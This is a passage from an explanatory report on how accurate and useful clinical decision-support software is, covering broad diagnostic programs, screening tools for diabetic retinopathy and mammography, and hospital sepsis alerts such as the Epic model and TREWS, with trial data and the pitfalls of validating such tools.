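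DXplain is still in use, and *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the same 36 cases. By then it covered 2,680 diseases, including the correct diagnosis for every case. The correct diagnosis was among its first 25 suggestions in 72% of cases when laboratory results were included and in 56% without them. These rates were somewhat higher than those of two language models from 2024, though the differences could be due to chance. Some of its failures came from faults in the profile of a single disease. For example, its profile of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, treated pain lasting for weeks as stronger evidence against the disease than it is. Other failures occurred when the findings were vague and fitted many diseases, because DXplain then favours common diseases over rare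 ones.

### Why these scores cannot be set beside the Leeds figures

The Leeds program was right in 91.8% of its first 304 patients, but this doesn't show that narrow programs are about twice as accurate as broad ones, because the cases differed in difficulty. The Leeds patients were all those admitted to one unit with acute abdominal pain, and many had ordinary appendicitis, while Berner and Friedman chose cases because they were hard. Doctors also did worse on the harder cases. The senior doctors in Leeds were right about 80% of the time, while Friedman's participants listed the correct diagnosis in fewer than 40% of cases before they had any help.

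The Calgary patients were less unusual but also differed from those in Leeds, because the researchers included only people whose illness was still unexplained on admission, which excluded most patients on the ward.

The tests also had different criteria for success. The Leeds program had to rank the correct answer first out of seven, which random guessing would do one time in seven. In Calgary, QMR only had to rank it among the first five, but it was choosing from more than 600 diseases, so five random picks would include the correct one less than 1% of the time. The correct disease came first in 23% of the Calgary cases, among the first five in about 40%, and somewhere on the list in 65%, so QMR's score depends on which criterion is used.

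A fairer method is to compare each program with doctors who saw the same patients. By that measure, the Leeds program was 12 percentage points ahead of the senior doctors in its own hospital, while INTERNIST-1 was seven points behind the patients' hospital doctors in 1982. This favours the narrow Leeds program, but it did not keep its lead in the Scottish tests. None of these studies ran a narrow and a broad program on the same patients.

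### The case for broad programs

Defenders of broad programs argue that a narrow tool cannot help until somebody knows what the problem is. MYCIN could advise on meningitis only after a doctor had suspected meningitis, and nobody seeing a patient with a cough would think to open a tool for actinomycosis. Pople argued in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* that doctors had been slow to adopt diagnostic programs largely because the designers had overlooked this difficulty.

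Broad programs may also remind doctors of diseases they haven't considered. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, a study of the broad program Isabel, argues that many diagnostic errors come from incomplete investigation of routine patients, and that reminders in these cases could improve safety more than expert advice on rare, puzzling ones. On this view, a program that is often wrong can still be useful if the doctor recognises its good suggestions. The two relevant additions per case in Berner's study and the 232 gains in Friedman's support this, but Friedman's 117 losses show that doctors don't always ignore the bad suggestions.

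Van Ginneken questioned this defence. A doctor who can tell that a program covers the patient's problem has already largely defined that problem, and otherwise doesn't know how far to trust the answer. But van Ginneken observed that nobody calls a textbook dangerous because it leaves diseases out. Readers can see what a book contains, and a program whose coverage was equally clear might earn similar trust.

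The best test of the defence so far is a randomised trial in four Swiss emergency departments. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, studied 1,204 adults with abdominal pain, fainting, unexplained fever or vague symptoms such as weakness. Each department alternated between periods with Isabel Pro, a commercial version of Isabel, and periods without it. Nurses reminded doctors to consult the program straight after examining a patient, and doctors did so for all but 40 of the 559 patients in the Isabel periods.

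The researchers recorded a possible diagnostic problem if, within two weeks, the patient's diagnosis changed, or the patient needed unplanned care, died, or was moved unexpectedly to intensive care soon after admission. This happened to 18% of patients in each group. The diagnosis changed for 7% of patients with the program and 9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors recorded no alternative to their main diagnosis for 79% of patients with the program and 78% without it. If a broad program is meant to make doctors consider more diseases, these records show little sign that it did.

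The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and every doctor also discussed each patient with a senior colleague, who may have supplied the same reminders as the program. Hautz and colleagues suggest that programs do better on written cases because these already contain all the relevant facts. In an emergency department, doctors collect the facts piece by piece, between interruptions, and a program can't correct for a sign that nobody noticed. They contrast their result with a review of many studies of decision support, mostly tools for single diseases, which estimated that it improved diagnoses by 9.9%. This is only indirect evidence for narrow tools, because the studies differed in much besides scope.

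Both van Ginneken and Feldman and colleagues have proposed a program that reads the patient's record and alerts doctors only when they seem to have overlooked a probable disease. Doctors wouldn't have to do the typing or suspect that they needed help, but false alarms would again be a problem. If a program checked every patient for DXplain's 2,680 diseases, with a specificity of 99.9% for each, it would raise an average of 2.7 false alarms per patient. Keeping this to one false alarm for every ten patients would require an average specificity of about 99.996%.

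## Screening tools for diabetic eye disease and breast cancer

Screening tools look for one disease in a defined group of people, so they avoid the many false alarms that a program covering thousands of diseases would produce. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. Several companies sell software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays). An earlier generation of mammography software had the same single task and did not improve screening, so narrow scope alone can't explain how well such tools work.

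### One question about the retina

IDx-DR needs two photographs of each eye, one of the area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one of the area around the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. An algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs are good enough, and if they aren't, the operator takes them again. If they are still too poor, the software reports insufficient quality instead of a result. A second algorithm has separate detectors for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines their output into one result for the patient. The US version reports whether it detected more than mild retinopathy. This threshold follows guidelines from the American Academy of Ophthalmology, which recommend considering treatment once retinopathy is more than mild.

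*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led the FDA to authorise the tool. Because the question was fixed, the researchers could settle the main terms of the trial in advance, with the FDA's advice. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin would decide who had more than mild retinopathy, using wider photographs and a scan that shows swelling in the retina. The researchers set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and calculated that they needed 149 people with the condition and 682 without it. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the manufacturer, which paid for the study, from changing it or seeing the results early.

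The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices in 2017. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Of the 819 participants with both a result from the software and a grade from the readers, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them. It also flagged 65 of the 621 others. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The software flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. It could not use the photographs of about 4% of participants.

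The sensitivity result is a little weaker than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. Another 40 participants had no grade from the readers, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory image set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the stricter reference standard, since the Wisconsin readers saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did. They also mention the lower quality of photographs taken by clinic staff.

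### When the photographs are not good enough

Poor photographs caused most of the problems when Google tried a similar tool in Thailand. The country had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. Google's software could read them in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the software. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a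 specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

The software was accurate when it gave an answer. In a later study of 7,651 Thai patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, it identified 91.4% of those with sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for local specialists, at almost the same specificity. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that rejection rates in that study still ranged from 8% to 39%.

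Recent results for IDx-DR show the same pattern. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested it on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes hospital, where staff did not use eye drops to widen the pupils. A third of the patients got no result, either because staff could not take all four photographs or because the software rejected them. The published percentages imply these counts:

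| IDx-DR result | More than mild retinopathy (313 patients) | No or mild retinopathy (1,403 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 165 | 164 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 798 |
| No result | 130 | 441 |

Sensitivity was 90% among patients with a result but only 53% among all patients. The second figure makes the tool look more dangerous than it is, because a clinic would refer anyone without a result to an eye specialist. Under that rule, 295 of the 313 patients with the condition, or 94%, would get a referral. Specialists would see 900 patients instead of 1,716, but nearly two-thirds of those 900 would be there only because the software had produced no result.

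Eye drops probably explain most of the difference from the US trial, in which operators gave them to anyone whose first photographs failed. About 24% of the US participants with a result had needed drops. Without them, roughly 27% of participants would have had no result, almost the same as the 28% of German patients whose complete sets of photographs the software rejected. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers an overlapping group of patients at the same hospital. The researchers avoided drops because they can harm some patients when no eye doctor is present. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres got a result. Patients without a result were about 15 years older on average than those with one, and cataracts were a common cause of failure.

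Practice also mattered. One medical student's share of unusable photographs fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. A clinic that screens only a few patients a month may therefore do worse than a trial site.

A tool that accepts poor photographs can be worse than one that rejects many of them, because rejections are inconvenient but staff at least know when the software has failed. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study of public clinics in India, human graders judged 50 eyes impossible to assess, and the software graded 46 of them anyway. It also detected only about a quarter of the eyes with macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can destroy sight.

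### Different tools for the same question

Tools for diabetic retinopathy do nearly the same task on nearly the same kind of photographs, yet they vary greatly in quality. Retinal Physician describes a test of eight of them, all approved for sale in Europe, on about 200,000 screening visits in London. Sensitivity for retinopathy that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. Among people with no retinopathy, the false alarm rate ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. If England used such software to decide which photographs a person should check, the best tool would remove 77% of cases from the queue and the worst would remove 26%. An earlier comparison of seven tools on photographs of 23,724 US veterans found sensitivities from 51% to 86%.

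These results suggest that narrow tools are not always reliable, but that they are easier to validate, since researchers could run all eight on the same patients and compare them directly. Each tool's performance also varied little with patients' age, sex, ethnicity or income, typically by less than two percentage points.

Results vary partly because makers set different thresholds for a referral. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR caught 141 of 142 patients who needed a referral but flagged 332 of all 758 patients, so more than half of its warnings were false. The German researchers tried changing the threshold of a rival tool, RetCAD, which gives each eye a score. At the maker's setting, it found 70% of patients with more than mild retinopathy. At a lower threshold it found 94%, but the share of other patients it wrongly flagged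 rose from 6% to 31%. They chose and tested the lower threshold on the same patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. A hospital that adjusts a tool in this way may fit it better to its own patients, but it can no longer rely on a trial that tested one locked setting.

Accurate screening is of little use if patients do not reach a specialist. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening during a clinic visit completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred in the usual way. A study of 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026), linked AI screening to more visits to eye specialists by at-risk patients, though it was not randomised. Such screening spares many patients a separate appointment, but a clinic must buy a camera,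 train an operator and find time to take the photographs.

### Why older mammography software did not help

Computer-aided detection, the first generation of mammography software, reached US hospitals in 1998. It marked spots on a mammogram that might be cancer. A radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram without the marks, then display them and look again at those spots. The software's task was as narrow as IDx-DR's, and it spread quickly once insurers paid extra for its use.

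Two large US studies of computer-aided detection for mammography found no benefit. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which had introduced the software. In those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 625,625 digital mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 whether or not they used the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without, and radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software missed more cancers when they used it.

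Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between centres may have affected the results. But comparing the same radiologists with and without the software removes differences between radiologists, one of the main alternative explanations, and a large benefit would have been hard to miss in so many examinations.

False marks are a likely explanation. Suppose the software leaves an average of two false marks on each examination, and a radiologist working alone would miss one cancer in every 1,000 women. Even if the software marks every missed cancer, the radiologist has to dismiss 2,000 false marks to find one. A radiologist who dismisses nearly every mark will probably dismiss some correct ones too, so alert fatigue can affect even a tool with a single purpose. Other radiologists may have relied on the software and looked less carefully where it left no mark.

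The software also could not reduce radiologists' work, because they used it after their own reading. It could lead to a second look or a recall, but it could not identify mammograms that needed less attention.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested newer software in Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software, Transpara, scored the cancer risk of each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

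*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women in the trial. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. In the full trial, the difference in cancers found was larger and statistically significant.

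The main question was whether screening with AI support would miss more cancers. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
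|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than about 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less frequent with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it passed narrowly. The trial shows that AI support is unlikely to lead to many more interval cancers than double reading, but not that it leads to fewer.

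The statistically significant rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the extra cancers found, some of which might never have caused harm.

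In the MASAI trial, AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000. The remaining extra cancers would have appeared at a later screening round or later in life, or would never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis). A European Cancer Prevention Organization expert panel on cancer screening considers a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round would test this better, since radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group if the software mostly found cancers early. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

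Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, which implies that about 12% of the examinations had two readers. For 100,000 women, double reading takes 200,000 readings, while one reading each plus a second for 12,000 women takes 112,000. The saving depends on Sweden's use of double reading. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to drop.

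MASAI was the only randomised trial of its kind to have reported results by early 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The British government announced a much larger one in 2025, with nearly 700,000 women. Other evidence is weaker but consistent with MASAI's results. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies in which AI support increased the number of cancers found by 17% and 18%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the software acted as an independent third reader. It could send a mammogram to a meeting of radiologists even if neither of the first two readers had seen a problem, and this improved on conventional reading.

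### What changed between the two generations

Both generations of software looked for breast cancer on screening mammograms, so the task cannot explain the difference between them. The software became more accurate. Engineers largely specified by hand the shapes and textures that the older programs looked for, whereas Transpara is a neural network that learned from examples. Its makers trained, validated and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer*.

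The older software could only raise suspicion about a spot, while the newer software's score for the whole examination also identifies women who probably don't have cancer, who are the great majority. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* distinguishes software that sorts examinations by risk from software that highlights suspicious findings. MASAI used both functions, but the sorting allowed the radiologists to concentrate their second readings on about an eighth of the women.

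The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every woman in the AI group had all of them. It also doesn't show that Transpara would have improved results at the American centres. Swedish radiologists raised false alarms in about 1.5% of women, compared with about 10% in Fenton's study, so they may have been better at ignoring false marks. An improved program might still have had little effect if used in the old way, after a single radiologist's reading.

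Results also apply only to the software version tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with the newer version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. It did no better on the mammograms of women who later had interval cancers, giving the highest score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for version 1.7. An upgrade may therefore improve scores for cancers that radiologists already find but do little for those they miss.

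### What the tools leave undone

Even with AI support, about one in five cancers in MASAI appeared after a normal screening result. Some tumours grow between screening rounds and others do not show on a mammogram, so better reading can't find every cancer. A woman who notices a lump after a normal result still needs to see a doctor.

IDx-DR has a similar limit. The pivotal trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters (drifting spots), since screening is for people without symptoms. Of the 11 participants with an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, the software flagged only five. It flagged 13 of the 26 who had signs that can indicate macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. These flags were for retinopathy, so a specialist who found glaucoma in one of those patients would have found it by chance.

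Abràmoff and colleagues defend leaving out glaucoma and macular degeneration because early detection of retinopathy has been shown to prevent blindness, while there was no comparable evidence for screening everyone for the other two diseases. They estimate that about two of the 819 participants might have had glaucoma and gone without a referral. That is a small number, but a patient told that an eye test was negative may not know that it covered only one disease, and may put off the full examination that would have found the others.

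Some newer tools cover all three diseases. *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model* reports results for one of them, RAIDS, on 110,784 people in China. For retinopathy, its sensitivity was 83.7% and its specificity 98.6%, compared with 87.2% and 90.7% for IDx-DR in the US trial. The patients and reference standards differed, so these figures don't show which tool is better, but they don't suggest that adding two diseases made the software much worse at detecting retinopathy.

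## Hospital sepsis alerts

A sepsis alert is a narrow tool because it gives one warning, that the patient may be developing sepsis. IDx-DR examines a patient's photographs once, at a visit meant for that purpose, but a sepsis alert runs on almost every adult in a hospital and recalculates each patient's risk several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the best-known sepsis alert, the Epic Sepsis Model. When researchers at one of these hospitals tested it, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

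### Three definitions of sepsis

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) put the number of US adults admitted to hospital with sepsis at 1.7 million a year, and cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in deaths. The first treatments are antibiotics and fluids, which every hospital has, so a warning a few hours earlier could save lives. The US government also judges hospitals partly on their sepsis care, which gives them another reason to want early warnings.

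No single test confirms sepsis, and its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. Researchers therefore use patients' records to decide afterwards who had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied the three definitions common in the United States to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. A revised version of the Epic model scored every patient, but staff did not see the scores.

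The table uses a standard measure called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Warnings that were right | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
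| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The last two columns assume a warning threshold that balances sensitivity against specificity. One definition of sepsis yields almost two and a half times as many cases as another, so a hospital can't know how accurate a sepsis tool is without knowing which definition its testers used.

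Two of these definitions also depend on what doctors did. Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to records, requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If every doctor missed a patient's sepsis, the patient would not count as a case, and a correct alert would count as a false alarm.

### The validation at Michigan Medicine

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic Systems' electronic record software. Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model adds up weighted information from the patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100.

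In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital. They counted only scores from before the patient developed sepsis, and treated a score of 6 or more as a warning. For every 1,000 stays, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No warning | 44 | 775 | 819 |
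| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity was 33%, specificity about 83% and positive predictive value 12%. The AUROC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined its target. Epic identified patients with sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, pointed out that a model trained this way learns to predict the cases clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise them.

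Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, and it cited better results from another health system, Prisma Health. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would have missed more. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

Tests elsewhere also gave poor results. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model identified 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its warnings were correct. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Like the Leeds program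 for abdominal pain, the model lost accuracy when the mix of patients changed.

### Inputs that contain the doctor's suspicion

The original model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. At 2:15 the model recalculates, and the order pushes the patient's score over the alert threshold. At 3:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who compares the last two times will credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is meant to predict.

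*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at a Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers scored the Epic model three times, using only predictions made before a different cutoff each time.

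| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a doctor's first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row covers the period when a doctor could learn something new from a warning. In that period, 5% of patients with a warning had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so a warning provided practically no information.

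Leakage is only part of the explanation, because a model also has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used data such as vital signs and nurses' assessments. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 for predictions made before the patient met the sepsis definition to 0.51 for those made before the first order. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting sepsis before anyone suspects it seems to be hard for any model, and including later predictions in a test obscures this.

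Other studies also found timing problems. In the county emergency departments, the median warning came only when the patient met the definition of sepsis. Becker's reports in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* that the Epic model missed more cases and gave later warnings than either of two older checklists of vital signs and laboratory results.

### Alerts per true case

In the Michigan validation, staff responding to the sepsis alert would have to assess 181 patients per 1,000 stays to find 22 with sepsis, or about eight assessments per true case. Doctors had already given most of those 22 patients timely antibiotics. Only about five had not received timely treatment, so staff would make 38 assessments for each patient the alert could have helped.

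Eight is also the minimum, because it assumes that staff assess each patient only once. A patient's score changes throughout a stay and can cross the threshold repeatedly. If staff reassessed patients at every warning to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would need 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

With this many false alarms, alert fatigue is likely. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, partly because of their workload. If staff responded to 13% of the alerts in the Michigan table and could not tell true alerts from false ones, they would respond to alerts for about three of the 66 patients with sepsis, which would reduce the tool's sensitivity in practice from 33% to about 4%.

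### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which the company Bayesian Health now sells. In 2022 they reported in *Nature Medicine* on its use at five hospitals, covering more than 764,000 patient encounters. When TREWS raises an alert, a clinician evaluates it on a page in the patient's record and enters whether the patient has sepsis. TREWS identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

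The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, which excludes many of the cases that a doctor had already recognised. The researchers compared patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for severity of illness, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of about 18%.

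This evidence is weaker than it may sound because TREWS had flagged the patients in both groups. The study compares quick responses with slow or absent ones, so it provides little evidence about what would have happened without the tool. Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly may have had more typical symptoms or been on better-staffed wards, and statistical adjustment can only remove differences that were recorded. The study does support the more modest conclusion that any benefit from an alert depends on someone acting on it.

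TREWS also creates less work for staff. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, gives its positive predictive value as about 27%, or roughly four alerts per true case. The hospital in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, which is based on interviews with 20 clinicians about TREWS, had previously used a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria. The 2026 commentary suggests that a major reason for TREWS's better record is that nurses and intensive care doctors helped to design it. But TREWS and the Epic model also differ in their training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support, and no study has isolated the effect of the design process.

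The FDA received Bayesian Health's application in March 2025 and cleared the tool on 30 April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Medical Device Network reports that the 2022 results supported the application. Cleveland Clinic (2025) had announced in September 2025, before the clearance, that 13 of its hospitals were already using the software.

### The revised Epic model

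Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. Epic trained this version on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital retrain it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained it. To compare the sites fairly, they found the threshold at which the model identified 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

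| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor's first relevant order, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found little or no loss when they stopped counting at the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. When they stopped at the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often order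 when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The new version may therefore still rely partly on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

The thresholds in the table show why a hospital can't copy another's settings. A threshold of 37 identified 60% of cases at Emory but would have identified a much smaller share at Michigan. The model's performance also varies within a hospital. Dutta and colleagues found that its AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill.

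The 60% sensitivity was calculated without some of the patients who had sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there to about 42%.

False alarms remain common. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study of 31,951 hospital stays, 14.5% of the patients whom the new version flagged had sepsis, or about six false alerts for each true one. At Mass General Brigham, the Massachusetts health system where Dutta and colleagues worked, no more than 50% of warnings were correct, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

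One way to raise that share is to assess only patients in whom a doctor already suspects infection, because sepsis is more common among them. This also avoids counting the doctor's suspicion as the tool's discovery. Xi (2026), in *An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy*, summarises a study in which Bhargava and colleagues tested such a tool on adults as they arrived at hospital. It was highly accurate at identifying sepsis and predicting how patients would fare. However, a tool restricted in this way cannot warn about patients whose infection nobody has noticed.

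### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that fewer patients die. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of machine-learning alerts, found that only three of its 11 studies had measured the effect on care or patients. One was a single-centre randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and about 60% without it. Another review, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies of several kinds of alert and found a 19% lower risk of death, though the studies measured deaths over different periods.

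The largest randomised trial, SCREEN, tested a much simpler alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. It used three signs: breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. If two of them were abnormal within 12 hours, the record system alerted the nurse and the doctor. Groups of wards switched the alert on in random order, and until then it ran without anyone seeing it. Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 patients:

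| | Alert visible | Alert hidden | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk |
| Began dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection (a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on) | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

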